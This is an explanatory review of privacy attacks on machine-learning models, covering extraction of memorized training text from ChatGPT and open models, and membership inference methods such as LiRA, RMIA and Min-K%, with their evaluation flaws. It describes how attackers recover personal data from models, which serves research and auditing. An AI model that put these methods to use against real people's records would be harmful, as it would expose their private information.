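Researchers had confirmed only 604 memorized passages from the GPT-2 attack, partly because they had to check them by hand. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the check by building a searchable index of the training data of nine open models. They then generated a billion tokens from each model, using short pieces of Wikipedia as prompts, and found that the older attack had worked far better than anyone had been able to verify. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, and each model produced hundreds of thousands to millions of distinct passages.

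Only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output in response to similar prompts was copied, so it at first seemed much safer. OpenAI had trained the model further to act as a helpful assistant, so it tended to reply to a piece of text instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues found a flaw that bypassed this behaviour and made the model output memorized text about 150 times as often.

Nasr et al. (2023) extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. The longest was over 4,000 characters. OpenAI's training data was secret, so they confirmed that the passages were memorized by finding them in nine terabytes of public web text. In a sample of 15,000 outputs produced by the attack, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

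The total amount of memorized text is much less certain. Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte, assuming that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages as the largest GPT-Neo model had. Using ChatGPT's own output, they calculated a statistical lower bound of 1.5 million 50-token passages. The count of confirmed passages was also too low. The automatic check had found 70 of 494 outputs on the web, but the team found 150 when they searched by hand.

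The flaw was specific to the version of ChatGPT in use in 2023, so the result doesn't describe current models. The team knew of no other commercial model that had the flaw. They reported it to OpenAI that August and waited 90 days before publishing.

Nasr and colleagues showed that further training can hide memorized text without removing it. They took 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each, much as in the 2022 test on GPT-Neo. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already output every one in full.

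## Membership inference judged by its confident guesses, 2021 to 2026

The GPT-2 attack used membership signals to pick 1,800 passages out of 600,000. Each wrong pick wasted a web search, while missing a memorized passage did little harm by comparison. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that false alarms matter more than misses to many attackers, so average accuracy is the wrong way to judge attacks. They proposed counting how many members an attack identifies while raising almost no false alarms. Their attack, LiRA, did far better on this measure than earlier ones, and both the measure and the attack became standard. Researchers have since disputed what LiRA's results imply for carefully trained models, and a 2026 study examined the question in detail.

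### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, so its accuracy is 0.1% × 1 + 99.9% × 0.5 = 50.05%. The other is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Despite their equal accuracy, the first attack reveals with certainty whether one person in a thousand was in the training data, while the second is useless against anyone.

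Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold has a similar problem. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time in a balanced test, but it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident of membership, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack can identify some non-members because a well-fitted model rarely has a high loss on its own training images, but it can't confidently identify members because many easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

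AUC doesn't solve the problem, because more than half of it comes from FPRs above 50%, which are useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less.

### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack, improves on Sablayrolles and colleagues' individual thresholds by also taking account of how much the reference models vary. To test Anna's record, the attacker proceeds as follows:

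1. Train many reference models, typically 256, each on a random half of the available records. About 128 of them will have trained on any given record, so the same models can be used to test every record.
2. Take the probability p that each reference model gives to Anna's real procedure, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models trained with her record, and another to those from models trained without it.
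4. Convert the hospital model's probability in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
5. Answer "member" if this ratio is above a threshold.

The conversion in step 2 spreads out probabilities near 1. For example, it turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.9999 into 9.2. The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, unlike the probabilities or the losses.

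Suppose the curves for Anna, who has an unusual history, are centred on 4 with her record and 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives her procedure a probability of 0.98, which converts to 3.9. The first curve is about 65 times as high as the second at this point, which is strong evidence that she is a member. Boris is a typical patient, and his curves are centred on 4.2 and 3.8, with the same standard deviation. If the model gives his procedure a probability of 0.98 too, the ratio is 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way.

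By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any chosen FPR. The lemma applies to the probability of the whole model, which nobody can calculate, so LiRA uses the model's confidence on one record instead. The normal curves also let the attacker estimate events as rare as one in 1,000, which simple counting can't do with only 128 models trained without Anna.

Each part of the attack raises its TPR. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 0% with a single loss threshold and 1.7% with a separate threshold for each image. Adding the conversion and the normal curves raised it to 5.6%. It reached 8.4% when the attacker also queried mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, which were probably also used in training.

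### Earlier attacks on the new measure

Carlini and colleagues tested earlier attacks on the same models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
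| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Long and colleagues' attack has the lowest accuracy because it makes confident guesses only about outliers, but on CIFAR-10 it identifies more members than any other attack except LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still identifies 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100.

Under the new measure, vulnerability was also less closely linked to overfitting. Among CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, some were 100 times as vulnerable as others. Unusual records were again the most exposed. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images with random labels to the training data, the curves for these images were much further apart than for ordinary ones.

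LiRA's reference models don't have to match the target exactly. The attack worked equally well when their training data had no images in common with the target's, and using a somewhat different network design made little difference. It did worse when the two sets of images came from different sources.

### Attacks with fewer reference models

An attacker who learns of Anna only after training the reference models would have to train new ones that include her record. The *offline* version of LiRA avoids this by using only models trained without her. It estimates how often such a model would be at least as confident as the hospital's. Anna's value lies 2.9 standard deviations above the centre of her "without" curve, and a model trained without her would score that high about once in 500 times. For Boris, a model trained without him would match or exceed the hospital's confidence almost half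 the time.

Carlini and colleagues reported a TPR of 7.1% for the offline attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% for the full attack. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri ran the original code and found the offline attack much weaker than published (*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, 2023). In a replication by Jebreel and Sánchez, the offline attack found at most 4.5% of members, while the full attack found 10.3% (*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, 2026).

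Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed an attack called RMIA that works with one or two reference models. For each record, the attacker calculates

ratio = (probability the target model gives to the right answer) / (average probability the reference models give to it).

If the hospital's model gives Anna's procedure a probability of 0.98 and the reference models average 0.70, her ratio is 1.4. The hospital's model may be more confident about everyone, so the attacker also calculates the ratio for many random patients. Anna's score is the share of those patients whose ratios are lower than hers, or lower by some chosen factor. If 970 of 1,000 patients have ratios below 1.4, her score is 0.97. When all the reference models were trained without Anna, the attacker first adjusts their average upwards, because training on a record usually raises its probability.

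| TPR at 0.01% FPR on CIFAR-10 | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reference model | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 4 reference models | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 254 reference models | 3.39% | 4.31% |

With one reference model, LiRA's AUC was 0.53, close to random guessing, while RMIA's was 0.69. With hundreds of reference models, RMIA's advantage is less certain. The two attacks were nearly equal on CIFAR-100, and Jebreel and Sánchez cite a study in which LiRA identified substantially more members. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that LiRA is widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability.

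In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), RMIA achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 against two public models that read chest X-rays. The attack used one downloaded model as its reference and needed no graphics processor. However, the members and non-members came from different hospital collections, and a model may be more confident about X-rays from the collection that supplied its training data, even those it never trained on.

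### When members are rare

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that most tests make LiRA look stronger than it would be in practice. The target models in these tests are overconfident about their training data, and researchers set the attack's threshold using the target's own members and non-members. They also test on equal numbers of members and non-members, and seldom check whether a second run flags the same records.

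The effect of the numbers follows from a short formula. If members make up a share π of the candidates,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Take an attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%:

| Share of members | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |

In the last case, an insurer testing 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, would flag 50 members and 99 non-members. To reach 95% precision, an attack needs a TPR at least 171 times its FPR when members are 10% of the candidates, and 1,881 times when they are 1%. In the original CIFAR-10 test, LiRA's TPR was 84 times its FPR at an FPR of 0.1%, but about 2,200 times at an FPR of 0.001%. An attacker can therefore be precise even when members are rare, but only by flagging fewer people.

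The right value of π depends on what the attacker already knows. It might be 1% for a name picked from the whole town, but much higher for someone who the insurer knows had surgery nearby that year.

### Better-trained models and thresholds set in advance

Jebreel and Sánchez attacked some models trained with the original settings and others trained with stronger regularization, such as more varied alterations of the images. A third group also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For each model they calculated the *loss ratio*, which is the average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data. The last column gives the better result from two versions of LiRA, one that estimates the width of the curves separately for each record and one that uses the same widths for all records.

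| Model | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original settings | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger regularization | 94.1% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, also pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, original settings | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger regularization | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, also pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
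| Shopping, original settings | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping, stronger regularization | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs, original settings | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |

Accuracy can hide a problem. The original CIFAR-10 model was only 6 points less accurate on new images than on training images, but its average loss was 71 times as high because its confidence was close to 100% on every training image. Across 41 configurations, LiRA's success generally rose with this loss ratio, so a developer can use the ratio as a rough warning sign that takes little compute. There were exceptions: the shopping model with a ratio of 1.7 leaked more than the CIFAR-10 model with 1.9, and the highest ratio did not produce the highest TPR.

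An outside attacker can't tune the threshold on the target model without knowing which records are members, so Jebreel and Sánchez used the median of the thresholds that worked on the reference models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. On the original CIFAR-10 model, precision stayed high, at 99.5% when 10% of the records were members and 94.7% when 1% were. On the regularized model, it fell to 90.9% and 66.5%. The members' and non-members' curves overlap more in such models, so the threshold lies far out in the tail, where small differences between models matter.

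Those lower figures come from the version of LiRA with separate widths. The version with shared widths had higher precision on the regularized model, at 96.7% and 80.1%, and found nearly three times as many members, though still only about 160 of 25,000 (0.64%). With pretraining, it found about 20 members, and its precision dropped to 83.5% and 59.3%.

### Do repeated runs flag the same records?

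Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices made in training. In each run they listed the images that LiRA correctly identified in at least one model at the 0.001% setting. On average, two lists shared 954 of the 2,142 images that appeared on either, a little under half. Only 367 of the 4,833 images that appeared on any list were on all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. At the 0.1% setting, this overlap was 15.2%.

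These percentages partly reflect a strict test, since one miss in 12 runs excludes an image. They also describe what happens when a developer retrains the model, whereas an insurer attacks the one model that the hospital released. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that the instability doesn't make that model safe. The instability is a bigger problem for a hospital that wants to use a single audit to find its vulnerable patients and remove their records before retraining.

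Rankings were more stable. Jebreel and Sánchez ranked all 50,000 images by how well LiRA could distinguish models trained with each image from models trained without it, and the rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83. Two runs shared about 330 of their 500 most vulnerable images. Of the images that made the top 1% in some run but missed it in another, about 90% were still in the top 6%. A hospital can therefore learn roughly which patients are most exposed, but should protect more than the top few in a single ranking. The method requires considerable computation, since training 256 small CIFAR-10 models took about 29 hours.

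### Five conditions for a genuine threat

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, by the same research group, sets five conditions that an attack must meet together to count as a genuine privacy threat:

1. The data could disclose something sensitive. This requires the dataset to cover a whole population, the known details to point to a single confidential value, and the attacker's prior knowledge to be plausible.
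2. The model doesn't overfit, which here means that its test accuracy is at most 10 points below its training accuracy.
3. The model is competitive, with a test accuracy within 5% of the best known result.
4. The attack is reliable, with almost no false positives and a precision of at least 95% when members are 10% of the candidates.
5. The attack is affordable. Training two or more extra models already counts as a high cost.

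The review checked 61 combinations of attack and dataset, covering 13 attacks. Only 16 combinations met the reliability condition, and none met all of the last four. The review concludes that these attacks are a weak threat to predictive models, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

The counts reflect past experiments more than what attackers could do. For 24 combinations, the original papers didn't report enough to judge overfitting, and an attack tested only on a mediocre model might also work on a good one. Jebreel and Sánchez's regularized CIFAR-10 model comes close to meeting the last four conditions. Its accuracy gap is under 5 points, LiRA with shared widths reaches 96.7% precision, and its test accuracy is less than half a point too low. It clearly fails only the condition on computation, and Knolle and colleagues' attack with a downloaded reference model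 shows that at least a weaker attack can require little computation.

The first condition is the most questionable. It rests on the plausible-deniability argument that Domingo-Ferrer also makes, which is weaker against an insurer that has Anna's complete record. An attack that met this condition could only reveal obvious membership, since a dataset covering a whole population includes everyone.

### The most exposed patients

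Even at a very low FPR, the TPR is an average over all members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) argues that an audit should measure the TPR for the most vulnerable record, by repeating the attack on many models. Averaging over even the 500 most vulnerable records severely understated the worst case. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified one record 99.9% of the time, while the average was 4%. To save computation, the paper recommends auditing with canaries such as mislabelled images, which are about as exposed as the worst real record. Developers who rely on defences without formal guarantees can object that such extreme cases are unrealistic.

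Knolle and colleagues looked for them among real patients, in seven collections of medical images, heart recordings and health records. They trained 200 models per collection, took steps against overfitting, and fitted LiRA's two normal curves to each record. From these they calculated an AUC for each record,

AUC = Φ((mean with the record − mean without it) / √(variance with + variance without)),

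where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. With the curves in the earlier example, Anna's AUC is 0.98 and Boris's is 0.61. A patient with several records gets the highest of their scores.

In every collection, the attack did little better than guessing overall, but a small group of patients were highly vulnerable. Larger models made more patients highly vulnerable. In a set of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest network, but for one in ten with the largest model reported, which was also much better at diagnosis. That model had been pretrained, so pretraining doesn't guarantee the protection that Jebreel and Sánchez observed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks also differed in size and design.

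Some emergency patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, complaints and vital signs. Records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency records as in the whole collection.

### Errors in the evaluation itself

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found two flaws that affect much of this evidence. The first is that every model's training data comes from the same pool. Models trained on random halves of one dataset share many records, so they vary less than models trained on fresh data would. This makes LiRA's curves too narrow, so they appear further apart than they should. If each model uses a share s of the pool, the variance is multiplied by roughly 1 − s,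 so using half the pool halves it. Correcting for this would lower Anna's AUC from 0.98 to 0.93.

Carlini and colleagues, Jebreel and Sánchez, and Knolle and colleagues all trained on about half of their data, so their figures are probably too high. This strengthens the finding that regularized models leak little on average, and weakens but doesn't remove the evidence about exposed patients. With a simple correction, an AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.88, but one of 0.999 would fall only to about 0.99. The correction can overcorrect, as it did on census data, because some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training and doesn't depend on the pool.

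The second flaw comes from applying one threshold to everyone's scores. An overall FPR of 0.1% could mean that each non-member has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, or that one in a hundred has a 10% chance and the rest have none. Jälkö and colleagues found that individual rates vary widely, and that pooling the scores overstates the average TPR and can change which of two defences looks more private. They propose measuring each record's value in standard deviations from the centre of its own "without" curve, as offline LiRA does, which gives every non-member about the same chance of a false alarm. An auditor can apply both this remedy and the simple variance correction without training more models.

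## Membership inference on large language models, 2021 to 2026

LiRA requires many reference models, and few researchers can afford to train even one large language model, so most attacks on these models use scores that require less computation. Several of these attacks seemed to work well until 2024, when researchers found that the tests had largely measured when a text was written. Attacks do much better on models trained on the same text several times, as often happens in fine-tuning. They may also do much better when large collections of text are tested together.

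### Scores that need no new models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) compared five membership scores that take little compute. All are based on the model's loss on each token of a text, and a lower score suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose the hospital's letter-writing model was trained on the first of two ten-token sentences but not the second. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to every token in the first sentence. In the second, it assigns 0.9 to each of eight tokens and 0.05 to each of the two tokens in an unusual drug name. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

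| Score | Calculation | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | average over all tokens | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reference | loss minus another model's loss | 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41 | 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 |
| Compression | loss divided by size after zlib compression | 0.69 / 60 = 0.0115 | 0.68 / 50 = 0.0136 |
| Neighbours | loss minus average loss on slightly altered copies | 0.69 − 1.00 = −0.31 | 0.68 − 0.72 = −0.04 |
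| Min-20% | average over the least likely 20% of tokens | 0.69 | 3.00 |

Loss alone can't show whether a sentence was in the training data or is just easy to predict. The reference and compression scores, used in the attack on GPT-2, correct for text that any model would predict easily. The neighbour score measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to the exact wording than to similar alternatives. Min-K%, published in 2023, scores only the least probable words in a text, assuming that training text seldom contains words to which the model assigns a very low probability.

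The reference score uses a single existing model. Choosing that model is hard because it should have trained on similar data but not on the same texts, and most developers collect whatever text they can find on the web. Duan and colleagues found that most of the reference models they tried gave poor results.

### Attacks that detected dates

Many developers don't disclose their training data, so researchers often chose test texts by date. In the best-known benchmark, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events written before 2017, and the non-members are pages written after the start of 2023. Any model trained on Wikipedia between those dates should have only the first group in its training data. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA against a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, and 0.88 against GPT-3 on a similar benchmark of books.

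Duan and colleagues instead attacked the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, comes with a randomly chosen test set that the models never trained on. With these non-members, no score had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except computer code. The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, over three years after the members. The results for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, were:

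| AUC on Wikipedia | Random non-members | Later non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

Both columns use the same model and the same source of members, so the higher scores come from the choice of non-members. Newer articles cover new events and use new terms, which raise the loss of any model trained before the articles were written.

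Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the attacks do so badly in the fair test. First, developers usually train a language model on an enormous dataset for about one pass, or *epoch*, so a single text leaves little trace. In models that other researchers had trained for several epochs, the attacks' success grew with the number of epochs. Second, non-members overlap with the training data. In the average Wikipedia non-member, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data, and for computer code the figure was 76.9%.

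The overlap makes membership hard to define. A copy of Anna's letter with one wrong word still contains her diagnosis, but an attack may classify it as a non-member. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token of a member with a random one, the attacks nearly always classified the altered text as a non-member. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members as members, the reference score flagged under 1% of the altered texts.

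### Classifiers that never use the model

If members and non-members differ in age or style, someone can tell them apart without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight published benchmarks. On WikiMIA, they labeled a text a member if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule found 52.3% of members and a classifier that only counted words found 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

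The other benchmarks had less obvious flaws. One treated all arXiv papers from before March 2023 as members and that month's papers as non-members. Das and colleagues labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best attack had identified 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. Even when the members came only from February and the non-members from March, guessing from a few telltale words identified 2.7% of members, slightly more than the best attack's 2.5%.

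These results show that success on these benchmarks isn't evidence of leakage. They don't prove that the attacks relied on dates, because the word-counting classifier learned from labelled examples, which an attacker using a score such as Min-K% doesn't have. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about the benchmarks in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024), and counted at least ten new attacks that relied on such data. Their own word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, about the same as Zaree and colleagues later reported for their attention-based attack.

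Such differences are hard to remove. In an earlier study, Meeus and others matched the original publication years of member and non-member books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Word counts still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Even after the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was 0.89, partly because the books posted later contained fewer offensive words.

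Even random splits can become unreliable if researchers filter them afterwards. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But Meeus and colleagues reached 0.783 on the same kind of selection using word counts, so most of the improvement may come from picking unusual non-members.

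Meeus and colleagues tested the older scores and five newer attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using random, lightly filtered non-members. No AUC exceeded 0.54 on any of the six sources. They also tested artificial passages that a research team had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens. For 100-token passages, the reference score's AUC was 0.54 at 10 repetitions, 0.62 at 100 and 0.70 at 1,000. The scores can therefore detect memorization, but at this scale of training they need a great deal of repetition.

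Some researchers still use the flawed benchmarks because they have few alternatives for commercial models. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, designed an attack that needs only a model's text output. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a document, generates many continuations, and measures how much of the real ending they reproduce. The researchers acknowledge that WikiMIA's member and non-member documents differ in age, and they built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles. This removes most topic differences but not every trace of the date, so their finding that GPT-4o resists the attack better than older models is tentative.

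### Thousands of reference models

The near-random results could mean either that the low-compute scores were too weak or that the models leaked too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had tried before. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from C4. For each experiment, they took a pool of up to 100 million pages and trained each model on a random half, so members and non-members did not differ in date or style.

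The experiments mostly used 128 reference models per attack, since doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. They are also relevant to the dispute over RMIA, the attack designed for few reference models. RMIA had a higher AUC than LiRA with four reference models (0.643 versus 0.594), but LiRA had the higher AUC with 64 (0.678 versus 0.658).

In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computation.

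| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beats random guessing, so the models leak membership information, but its AUC stays below 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected models of every size to be similarly vulnerable, because the amount of training data grew with model size. They could not explain why vulnerability varied irregularly instead. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million pages, larger models consistently leaked more.

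Repetition had a much stronger effect. The attack's AUC against a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one epoch on the full dataset. Training for two epochs on half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised it to 0.744. Against a 140-million-parameter model trained on only 524,000 pages, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after 13.

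The rise from 0.620 to 0.744 came from better guesses on average, but at very low false positive rates the attack found slightly fewer members after the second epoch than after the first. An insurer who needs to be nearly certain about Anna would therefore not have benefited from the second epoch.

Within a single epoch, pages that came late in training were easier to identify, as were longer pages and those with unusual words. Hayes and colleagues also measured how often the attack identified each page across about 64 models trained on that page. The average was 54%, and for many pages the result depended on which model they attacked.

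Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting. That is a reasonable practical guide, because an outsider could hardly train 128 models on the developer's own data with the developer's own settings, but the results don't rule out a better attack. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the AUCs show no trend that would support a forecast for larger models.

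### Membership without extraction

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the pages most exposed to membership inference were easy to extract. They took the 1,000 pages with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model; 713 of these pages were members. For each page, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly.

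For the most extractable member, that probability was about one in 100,000. If *p* is the probability of success on one attempt, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p),

which is about 230,000 here. The other members would need even more attempts, and the LiRA score showed no correlation with how easy a page was to extract.

LiRA detects a change in the loss, while extraction depends on how probable the exact text is. If training on Anna's letter raised the probability of its second page from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁵, LiRA might detect the change, but the model would still practically never write the page. A hospital therefore can't use a membership test to find the letters its model might reproduce. The experiment is weaker evidence about large models and heavily repeated text, where most successful extraction has taken place, because its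 model was small and trained on each page once.

### Fine-tuned models

A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own letters has a small dataset and usually trains on it for several epochs. Both make membership inference easier. If the original model is public, the attacker can also use it as a reference model, because it never trained on the letters.

The simplest attack measures how much fine-tuning lowered the model's loss on each token of a hospital letter, then averages over all the tokens. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a few tokens dominate this average. Fine-tuning makes the hospital's jargon far more predictable in every letter, including letters the model didn't train on. Their attack slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the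 lower loss within it.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on five tokens of Anna's letter, which is a member. On a non-member, it falls by 5.0 on one piece of jargon and then rises by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The average drop is 0.3 for Anna's letter and 0.8 for the non-member, so the simple attack wrongly ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member. With windows of two tokens, the fine-tuned model has a lower loss in all four of Anna's windows but in only one of the non-member's four. The real attack combines windows of several lengths.

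Across 11 datasets, the average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 14.6%, compared with 5.2%. The controls look sound. In the experiment that the paper describes in most detail, a Pythia model was trained for three epochs on 10,000 texts, and the non-members were 10,000 held-out texts from the same source. The attacker needs the loss on every token, which requires either the model's parameters or a service that reports these values.

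*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. GPT-4 turned each record into four multiple-choice questions, such as who wrote a given article, and the attack labelled the record a member if the fine-tuned model got at least two right. The average AUC over six models was 0.873. On artificial patient records listing details such as age, hospital and treatment, it was 0.815.

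This test also avoids the date problem, because the researchers used data published after the models' original training and split each dataset into members and non-members. That is a better control than the one Ranjan and colleagues used for their gradient-based attack. But the open models trained for 100 or 200 epochs on 432 to 5,000 records, in some cases until the loss was almost zero. Few developers would do this, so their results describe extreme memorization. GPT-4o had an average AUC of 0.95 with settings that OpenAI's service chose automatically, which may be closer to ordinary practice.

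The quiz also produces many false alarms. With four options per question, a model guessing at random gets at least two of four questions right 26% of the time. If 1% of the candidates were members, over 96% of the people flagged would be non-members, even if the attack found every member.

### Whole documents and collections

An attacker with many texts from one source can combine weak evidence about each. If the scores of individual paragraphs follow bell curves of equal width and are independent, the AUC for the average of *n* paragraphs is

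AUCₙ = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁)),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. An AUC of 0.52 for one paragraph becomes 0.69 for 100 paragraphs and 0.94 for 1,000.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) used this idea to combine paragraph scores into scores for documents and collections. They concluded that membership inference works on large language models, but only with many documents at once. This fits Meeus and colleagues' finding that attacks on single arXiv papers did little better than chance on a random split. Paragraphs of one paper resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

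The method may work for a publisher with thousands of articles, but not for an insurer with one letter. It also magnifies errors, because a slight difference in style between members and non-members adds up over 1,000 paragraphs just as a real membership signal does.

### Can an attack prove what a model trained on?

Newspapers, artists and programmers have sued AI developers over the use of their work, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described how a developer could challenge such evidence in court. They found that attacks often misclassify non-members that closely resemble a member, so the developer could show the judge how often the test is wrong about such records.

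Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue more generally that outsiders cannot show that a test has a low false positive rate. To be convincing, a test must rarely give a positive result for a work that the developer did not use. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times without the work and counting how often the test is still positive. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

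Testing other texts on the existing model doesn't show how often the test would wrongly identify a particular article as training data. Suppose half of all models trained without the article would have a low loss on it, while every model has a high loss on the comparison articles. The test would appear to raise no false alarms, but it would be wrong about this article for half of the models trained without it.

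Comparison articles published after a model's cutoff also differ in date from the suspected members. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but a result from them applies only to the last few weeks of data. The developer may also have collected articles from that source much earlier, in which case none of the compared articles are members.

Maini, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2024 that authors compare a published work with unpublished drafts to test whether a model trained on the published version. Zhang and colleagues reply that publishing a work also changes the rest of the web. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne", a model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it has learned the name from reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites. The test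 would then falsely indicate that the model trained on the books.

The argument rules out a reliable error rate, but courts also weigh evidence that falls short of proof. According to *When language models remember too much*, a report by the German research centre RC Trust, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal said at a symposium in October 2026 that membership inference can provide evidence, but not definitive proof, that a book was in the training data.

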